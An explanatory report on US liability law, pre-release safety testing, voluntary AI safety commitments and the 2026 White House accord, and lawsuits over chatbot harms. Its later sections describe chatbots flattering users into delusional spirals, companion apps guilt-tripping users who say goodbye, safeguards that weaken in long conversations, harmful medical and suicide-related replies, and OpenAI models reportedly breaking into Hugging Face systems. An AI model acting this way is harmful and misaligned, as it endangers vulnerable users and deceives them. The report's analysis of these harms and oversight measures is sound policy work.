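# Legal liability and safety testing before AI products are released, and laws on chatbot harms

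## How law deals with unsafe products, and where AI chatbots stand

US law usually lets a company release an AI chatbot without passing a safety test, and courts have not settled when the company must pay if the chatbot harms someone. Legislators, judges and advocacy groups are debating both issues. Some want companies to test chatbots before release, while others want to make it easier to sue afterwards. Much of the debate draws on older rules for drugs, cars and toys.

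A chatbot is a program that simulates conversation by generating replies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) gives the early example of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist using keyword rules and scripted answers. Its programmer wrote the reply templates in advance, and the program often filled them in with the user's own words. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which compose new text each time, so their makers have less control over the output. Some, like ChatGPT, are general-purpose. Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, simulate friendship, romance or emotional support, though many people use general-purpose chatbots that way too.

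### Before release and after harm

A legislature worried about a dangerous product can impose a pre-market obligation, a duty that the firm must meet before release. The strictest version is pre-market approval, which requires a public authority's permission. Alternatively, the legislature can let injured people sue or officials impose penalties after something goes wrong. Pre-market obligations can prevent the first injury, but they put costs on safe products as well as dangerous ones, and they catch only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Lawsuits cost a careful firm much less, but they come too late for the first victim and deter only firms that expect to lose.

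New drugs face the strictest review before sale. The maker runs laboratory and animal tests, then tests in people, and sends the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which generally does no testing of its own. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency generally expects two well-designed clinical trials and approves the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks. An approved drug can still cause harm, and a risk that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment. For serious illnesses, the FDA can also approve a drug on early signs of benefit, require more trials after it goes on sale, and withdraw approval if those trials don't confirm the benefit.

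Cars, by contrast, don't need government approval before they are sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. Under NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025), manufacturers need only use "reasonable care" in certifying. If a vehicle violates a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the agency and the owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA can also order a recall, and violations can bring civil penalties of up to $27,168 each. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* attributes an 80% fall in the fatality rate over six decades to federal standards, new vehicle designs and greater automation. That fall came without advance approval, although the figure doesn't separate the effect of the standards from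 the effect of better engineering.

The law requires outside testing of children's toys but not government permission to sell them. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's (CPSC's) *Third Party Testing Guidance*, a manufacturer or importer must have nearly every children's product tested by a CPSC-accepted laboratory, then issue a certificate based on passing results. It must also retest whatever a later material change affects and test periodically while production continues. The CPSC applies the testing rule to toys for children aged 12 or under. The mandatory toy standard covers hazards including small parts, magnets, sharp edges, batteries, and heavy metals. It also has a section on toys loud enough to damage hearing, but none on the words a talking toy produces.

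A toy with a chatbot inside could pass every required test of its seams and magnets and still give unsafe answers. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven such toys. Two of them, one a $120 stuffed panda, gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find dangerous items around the house. Their safety filters became less reliable as the conversations went on.

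Ordinary software usually doesn't have to pass a test required by law before release. A developer can sell a game or a budgeting app the day it is finished and fix faults later through updates. Exceptions depend on what the software is used for. The FDA, for example, regulates some software as a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the FDA places generative AI products on a "spectrum" from those outside its authority to those it focuses on, and concedes that this has confused users. Chatbots have mostly been released the same way as other software. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to change this, points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children.

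### What an injured person can claim

Lawsuits over injuries mostly rest on tort law, the rules about harms that one person wrongfully causes another. Most of it is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists its purposes as compensating injured people, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver looks at a phone instead of the road and hits someone. The injured person, called the plaintiff, usually has to prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes. The duty is usually a duty of care, which requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Its demands depend on who owes it, so a driver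 owes pedestrians reasonable care, while a doctor owes patients the prevailing standard of care in the medical profession.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show both that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could have anticipated the injury. If a shop leaves a spill on the floor and a customer slips and breaks a wrist, the customer can show both. If lightning then strikes the ambulance and burns the customer, the spill is still a but-for cause of the burns, since the customer would not otherwise have been in the ambulance, but a court would be unlikely to make the shop pay for them.

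Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The best-known example is product liability, the rules under which makers and sellers are liable for defective products. Someone burned when a new toaster bursts into flames must show that a commercial seller sold it in a defective condition and that the defect caused the burn, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts justify this partly by reasoning that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, better than the injured person can. In the landmark case, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck the user's forehead. California's Supreme Court held the manufacturer liable even though the lower court had found no negligence.

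The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) sorts defects into three kinds and illustrates each with a case:

- A manufacturing defect is a mistake in one unit, which departs from its own design. A child suffered burns while playing with a disposable lighter whose safety latch had come off, and the court thought a jury might find that this particular lighter was "a lemon".
- A design defect is a danger in the whole product line, often shown by pointing to a safer feasible design. A machine in a factory injured a worker's hand, and the employer was able to fit a guard afterwards.
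- A warning defect is a failure to tell users properly about a hidden danger. A smoke detector came with advice on where not to mount it, but the advice sat in a seven-page pamphlet of small, tight print.

In all three cases, the court decided only that the claim was strong enough to go forward. The design and warning categories seem to fit chatbots best, since plaintiffs rarely complain that one customer received a faulty copy. In these categories, "strict" liability is often less strict than it sounds, because most courts judge a design by weighing the safety gained from a change against its cost. That is close to asking whether the maker behaved reasonably.

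A private right of action is a provision in a law that lets injured people sue, rather than leaving enforcement to officials. Illinois's biometric privacy law has one, so if a company unlawfully collects a scan of someone's face, that person can sue without waiting for the state's attorney general to act.

A safe harbor protects firms from liability if they meet stated conditions. Copyright law offers one to websites that host their users' videos. Broadly, a site owes no damages for hosting a pirated clip if it promptly removes the clip when the copyright owner complains and meets some other conditions.

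Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, though it can leave the states some room. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, uses the Clean Water Act to illustrate a federal "floor": states may set stricter water standards than the federal one, but not weaker ones. A federal "ceiling" would forbid stricter state rules as well. Congress can write preemption into a statute, and courts can also infer it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) cites *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety regulation displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover.

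### How a chatbot reaches the public

The developer, the company that builds the model, first pretrains it on enormous amounts of text, which teaches it to predict the next word. The developer then fine-tunes the model, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a trial-and-error method that rewards responses people prefer. Next, developers typically test the model, for instance by having people try to provoke dangerous answers, and add safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. Finally, the developer releases the model through its own app, through a connection that other companies' software can use, or by publishing the model's files for anyone to download.

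The deployer is the company that offers the model to users in a product. It may be the firm that developed the model, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, or another business, such as a retailer with a customer-service assistant or a toymaker with a talking panda. The deployer commonly writes the standing instructions that give the chatbot its name, manner and limits, and decides whether to check users' ages. This division of labor makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over harm to an underage user, the plaintiff sued both the company behind the character chatbot and Google, whose language model the chatbot allegedly used. The court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about its design, a point on which courts have differed, and allowed product claims against Google as the maker of a component part. The ruling let claims proceed without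 deciding whether either company was at fault. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of August 2026, lawsuits over health-related AI, in which it includes the character-chatbot cases, had produced no findings on the merits.

Both companies can keep changing the product after release. The developer can swap in a new model under the same name, and the deployer can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or add a memory of past conversations. A toymaker who changed the paint on a doll might well have to retest it, but no general federal rule requires a chatbot company to retest after an update. The filters in the toys PIRG tested weakened within a single conversation, so a test of the first few exchanges is poor evidence of how a chatbot will behave much later in the conversation.

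The companies therefore decide whether to release their products, the developer for the model and the deployer for the app. The federal government has asked for promises about how they run themselves. On September 29, 2026, six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves". The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

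Retailers can set stricter requirements than the law does. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that brands selling AI toys on its platform "must be pre-approved" and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. This is a real check before sale, but it is a private policy that Amazon can loosen at will and toymakers can avoid by selling elsewhere.

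### Four different duties

People who call for "safety testing" or "accountability" may mean any of four duties, and a law can impose one without the others.

- A duty to test obliges the firm to look for dangers. By itself it leaves the firm free to launch whatever the results.
- A duty to publish tests obliges the firm to show others what it found. If no law also requires testing, a firm that ran no tests may have nothing to show.
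- A duty to pass tests bars release until the product meets a standard. Somebody has to write the standard and somebody has to judge the result: the FDA for drugs, an accepted laboratory for toys.
- A duty to pay for harm leaves the launch decision with the firm and puts a price on getting it wrong.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, relies almost entirely on a duty to pay for harm. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, groups, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers in federal court. Deployers would be liable for harm if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, stresses that the bill does not require particular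 development steps. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for a combination of safety evaluations for minors, public reports of the results, and a duty of care that courts can enforce.

The duties also affect one another. Passing a test does not automatically end the duty to pay, because under strict liability a manufacturer can owe damages even if it took every possible precaution. A legislature can change that by creating a safe harbor for firms that pass or by preempting state lawsuits. A duty to pay alone gives a firm reasons both for and against testing, since testing may prevent injuries but also creates a record that plaintiffs can use. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Bartholomew*, a car rolled backwards and severely injured its owner. The plaintiff showed the jury evidence that Ford had known of the transmission defect and had changed the part in later models, and the jury found for the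 plaintiff.

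## Has voluntary self-regulation by AI firms failed?

Advocates of binding rules usually argue that AI firms broke many of their safety promises, watered others down, or worded them so loosely that no outsider could check them. They add that competition rewards whoever releases first, and that serious harm followed. They conclude that Congress should replace the promises with legal duties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar argument, pointing out that Google's and OpenAI's child-safety features are largely voluntary, so either company could quietly drop them, and that companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Some steps in this argument have much better support than others. The conclusion also assumes, though advocates rarely say so, that the law Congress would actually pass would work better than the companies' promises.

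### Where the "half kept" figure comes from

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). Among other things, the companies agreed to red-team their models (have people try to make them misbehave), share information about risks, guard the files that make up a trained model, and publish what their systems can and can't do.

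In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their coauthors.

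The average score was 53% across a group that included business-software companies like Adobe and Salesforce as well as the leading AI labs. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%. The five companies that signed both these commitments and the 2026 White House accord averaged about 71%.

It is also an average of something other than promises kept. A zero means that the search found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. A firm could guard its model files well and sensibly keep quiet about how. On that commitment, eleven companies scored zero. (The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section as 22.9%. The company scores in the paper fit the lower figure.)

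Companies earned other points easily. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true share of kept promises could therefore be above or below half. The researchers also could not tell whether companies that scored well acted because of their promises or would have done the same things anyway.

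The study is much better evidence that nobody could check the promises. The White House set up no way to monitor them, and some were worded too vaguely to check. For example, companies committed "generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without saying what would count. More than a year after most of the companies had signed, four researchers who went through hundreds of documents still could not establish what many of the companies had done.

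Broader scorecards are harsher, but they don't measure whether companies kept their promises. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or slightly worse. A low grade suggests that a firm is doing too little, but it reflects the experts' view of what is adequate, and the institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored how much developers disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed some of the indicators. Both scorecards are about a year old, and the industry changes quickly.

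### When firms rewrite their own rules

Most leading developers have published a safety framework that sets out which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find any. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they can also change them.

Anthropic made one of the strongest promises in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world might be less safe, and that no company could put some of the most demanding safeguards in place alone. It offered a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports instead.

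OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and keeping OpenAI's safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers that the framework tracks, which may matter more to people worried about chatbots that manipulate their users. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and other policies.

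In 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on the abilities and safety tests of significant new models. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, but it didn't publish the first such report, called a model card, until about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that Google called the release "experimental" and said the card would come with the full launch. The 2023 commitment set no deadline, so Google could say that it had kept its word. But the public was already using the model without the report that was supposed to tell them about its risks.

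Shortened testing is harder to document, since firms don't usually announce it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. Staff had raised concerns months before OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This account is a newspaper's reading of internal emails, not a finding by a court or regulator. If it is right, outsiders learned of the shortcut only because someone showed the emails to a reporter.

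These cases differ considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules publicly and gave reasons. A policy from 2023 should change as people learn more about the technology, so a revision is not necessarily a betrayal. But each company loosened a requirement that might have slowed it relative to competitors, and nobody outside either company had the power to object.

Another disputed promise concerns computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight state attorneys general, who allege that an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research was part of a "façade of safety".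 Because the 2023 pledge specified an amount, it should be easy to check against OpenAI's records, but a lawsuit may be the only way for outsiders to see them.

### Does competition reward early release?

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited competitors when they loosened their rules, which is direct evidence that competition weakens voluntary rules. A firm that spends an extra month testing bears the full cost in staff time and lost customers, while most of the people it protects are not its shareholders. A rival that skips the extra testing may also take its customers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, makes the same point and calls for legal liability and a change to "race dynamics" whose costs fall on the public.

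Companies that offer chatbots to teenagers face a second pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation suspects that teenagers gravitate toward products with fewer safeguards, and cites the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual roleplay. It also cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention". If teenagers do prefer products with fewer safeguards, a careful company loses customers even when it launches at the same time as its competitors.

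The best reply is that unsafe products are bad for business too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House in September 2026, "Safety is how trust is earned." There is some evidence that firms act on this. According to Basu, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more independent. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may have cost it little.

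Concern for reputation restrains firms most when customers can see the danger. A business will notice if its assistant keeps getting prices wrong, but a parent may not know what a chatbot says to a child, and no customer can see whether a company skipped a security check. So competition probably pushes firms toward early release, most strongly where the harm is hidden or falls on someone else. Anthropic's recent delay shows that firms don't always give in to that pressure.

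### Promises that never covered the harm

The next step in the argument is that serious harm followed. Families and officials have alleged serious harm, including the deaths of users, but how strong the evidence is that chatbots caused it is a separate question. Even if they did, the argument holds only if firms would have prevented the harm by keeping their promises.

The link between the 2023 voluntary commitments and many chatbot cases is weak. The commitments were mainly about things like weapons, hacking, the theft of models and fake images. Only one of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from them concerns protecting children. Character.AI, the company at the center of many of the claims about teenagers, never signed them. The chatbot cases therefore mostly expose a lack of promises. This arguably strengthens the case for legislation, because voluntary commitments don't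 bind companies that don't make them.

OpenAI did sign, and it also made its own safety claims. The eight attorneys general mainly accuse it of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Bernard and Hendrix also describe the accusation that OpenAI hurtled "from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing". If the states prove this, they will have shown both a false assurance and a harm. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

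### What firms have done without being forced

Firms have also introduced safeguards that no federal law required. In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT, which let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. A month later Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

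OpenAI and Character.AI acted voluntarily in the sense that no statute required them to act, but both had good reason to expect legal trouble if they did nothing. OpenAI introduced its controls about a month after a family sued it over a teenager's death. Character.AI made its announcement the day after two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots. Defenders of self-regulation can cite these cases as successes, but people who think firms act only under threat can also cite them as evidence.

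In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave access to outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. This is much more access than outsiders had in 2023, when they had to piece together a company's conduct from its blog posts.

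On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model do what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

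The training delay is a real setback for a company in a race, and it is evidence against the claim that competition always wins. But its effect on the race seems tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate covers only timing, not what Anthropic's safety staff achieve with the extra weeks. Still, it suggests that one firm can do little to slow the field by itself. Anthropic gave that as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, and it now decides for itself whether to do so.

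### The White House Accord

The federal government's main answer to these worries is the September accord. Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the signatories are Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, are not among them. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that the signatories agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that hack into systems;
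- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord came without dates. The White House task force on AI, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, agreed on some with the companies on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

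| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet and check that the company is complying |

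The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has an auditor. But hiring an auditor is the easy part, and Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The standards due in January are each company's own, and the companies agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting.

The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would step in. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. A firm that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving them. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws and are already using them against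 OpenAI. A company that breaks its pledge could therefore still end up in court if it had used the pledge to reassure the public, though no court has tested this with the accord.

The signatories disagree about how much the text settles. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start, and it allows for the measures to become law later. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu interprets as saying the work is finished.

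The accord changes little for people worried about companion chatbots. It names hacking and weapons as dangers but doesn't specifically address children or emotional dependence. It also applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, while many companion apps run on someone else's model.

### Does outside auditing answer the complaint?

Part of the complaint about self-regulation was that nobody could check whether firms kept their promises. An auditor with real access to a firm can check this. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, may be able to find out whether a promised test took place, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents. If the auditor can also publish its findings, the public will know as well.

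The accord is weaker than the embedded assessments on this point. Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what they find, so an investor, a parent or a senator might know only that an audit took place. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role, and open to public verification. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, mainly because it sets deadlines, but it does much less to improve public verification.

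The other part of the complaint was that nothing happens when a company breaks its word, and auditing alone doesn't solve that. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change course, while METR can only write a report. Financial audits are perhaps a better comparison, since US public companies also choose and pay their own auditors. But federal law requires those audits, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. In 2002, Congress also created a body to inspect audit firms, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies whose auditors had approved the books. The accord doesn't stop an AI company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions from hiring a different auditor the next year.

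Outside auditing addresses the complaint about secrecy to the extent that auditors can see the evidence and publish their findings. The complaint about enforcement remains, because the public must still trust the company to choose a good auditor and act on what it finds.

### "Failed", "insufficient" and "law would do better"

People who say that self-regulation has failed may mean either that firms didn't do what they promised or that self-regulation didn't prevent harm. The record on promises is mixed. The leading labs documented most of what they agreed to in 2023, but some firms later weakened important promises, and many promises were too vague to break. Whether self-regulation failed to prevent harm depends on what harm chatbots caused and whether any promise covered it.

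It is easier to show that self-regulation is insufficient, which doesn't require proving bad faith. Promises don't bind companies that never made them. A company that made a promise can withdraw it, as Anthropic did, even for reasons it thinks are good. A company that quietly breaks a promise usually faces no consequences. Someone can accept all of this and still give Anthropic and OpenAI credit for giving METR access.

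The evidence that law would do better than voluntary commitments is thin. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that there is little data yet on how either voluntary or mandatory AI policies perform. They also note that voluntary policies let companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than minimizing their legal risk. Laws can also become outdated. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had helped to make the proposals in an earlier House report on AI "obsolete". A statute requiring firms to "advance privacy" would be as hard to apply as the 2023 promise was.

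Supporters of a duty of care reply that it wouldn't become outdated, because courts regularly apply the old standard of reasonable care to new facts. Congress therefore wouldn't have to predict how chatbots will change. But firms would find out exactly what they must do to meet the standard only when somebody sues.

A statute covers firms that would never sign a pledge, and firms can't revise it when a competitor pulls ahead. Whether it makes chatbots safer depends on which duty Congress chooses. If Congress only made the accord's four layers compulsory, the law would still miss many companion apps, and a company could still launch a model after a bad audit.

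## What harm chatbots are said to do to users, and how strong the evidence is

Much of the case for regulating chatbots rests on harm they have allegedly done to their users. Families and state officials blame chatbots for suicides, delusions, sexual conversations with children, emotional dependence, bad medical advice and violence. There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously to vulnerable people. Much less is known about how often these responses leave someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and almost nothing is known about whether they have increased the number of suicides.

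### How a chatbot might cause each harm

In cases of suicide and self-harm, critics mainly blame safeguards that weaken in long conversations. A chatbot may suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but its safety training can become less effective as the conversation continues. OpenAI has acknowledged this and said it was strengthening its safeguards. Teenagers are especially hard to protect because they often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests in which researchers posed as distressed users. Newer chatbots handled explicit statements much better than older ones, but they still missed warning signs spread over several messages. In one test, 44% of the answers given to a fictional 13-year-old were harmful. Companion chatbots generally did worse than general-purpose ones.

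The main suspected cause of chatbot-related delusions is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Training that rewards the responses people prefer also tends to reward agreeing with them. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbor is spying on him. A sycophantic chatbot agrees and adds a supporting detail, possibly invented. He becomes more confident and says so, and the chatbot agrees with the stronger claim. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this loop could mislead even a perfectly rational user. If the chatbot remembers past conversations, the belief can carry over into the next one.

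Sexual conversations between chatbots and minors depend on a human-like persona and weak age checks. A character designed to play a romantic partner will usually continue a romantic scene unless the app detects that the user is a child.

A persona can also encourage emotional dependence. If a chatbot has a name and a personality and remembers a user's problems, leaving it can feel like abandoning a friend. Some apps add prompts to stay or return. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. These tactics kept people engaged longer.

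Medical advice from chatbots is dangerous partly because they state wrong answers as confidently as right ones. They may also agree with a patient who would rather not see a doctor. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

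Plaintiffs in cases about violence blame flattery too, since a chatbot that endorses a user's grievances may make violence seem justified. The heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her before he killed her and himself, Fortune (2025) reported. Seven other families sued OpenAI after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. They allege that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Thirty more people who were at the school sued in September, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

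### What the lawsuits allege

In the first major suits against Character.AI, families claimed that its characters had contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged others to be violent toward their families. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, including *Garcia*, so no jury will decide what caused the deaths in those cases. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October.

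OpenAI now faces many more suits, most of them in San Francisco. In February 2026 a California judge approved coordinating twelve of them, so one trial judge can manage them together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July, that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

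Lawyers expect several suits from October to join the proceeding. One is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing his family, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him, over three months of philosophical conversations, that life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs say that months of talking to ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on December 1, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

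In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix note that these suits share lawyers and long passages of text.

The eight states allege that OpenAI gave false assurances of safety, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. They also allege that the company used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Focusing on deception may let the states avoid the hardest problem in the families' cases, because they might be able to prove that a safety claim was false without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

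OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October and rated it an "unacceptable risk", partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional.

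By early December no court had found that a chatbot caused any of these deaths or injuries. A complaint is one side's account, and plaintiffs naturally quote the worst of what may be thousands of messages. Many of the allegations rest on saved conversations, so a court can check what the chatbot wrote, but it will be much harder to establish why the user died.

### What companies' own records show

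Internal documents are better evidence than a complaint of what a company knew or allowed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had permitted its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages. The guidelines don't show how many children had such conversations or how the conversations affected them.

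OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates the share of users who show signs of a crisis in a typical week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy (2025).

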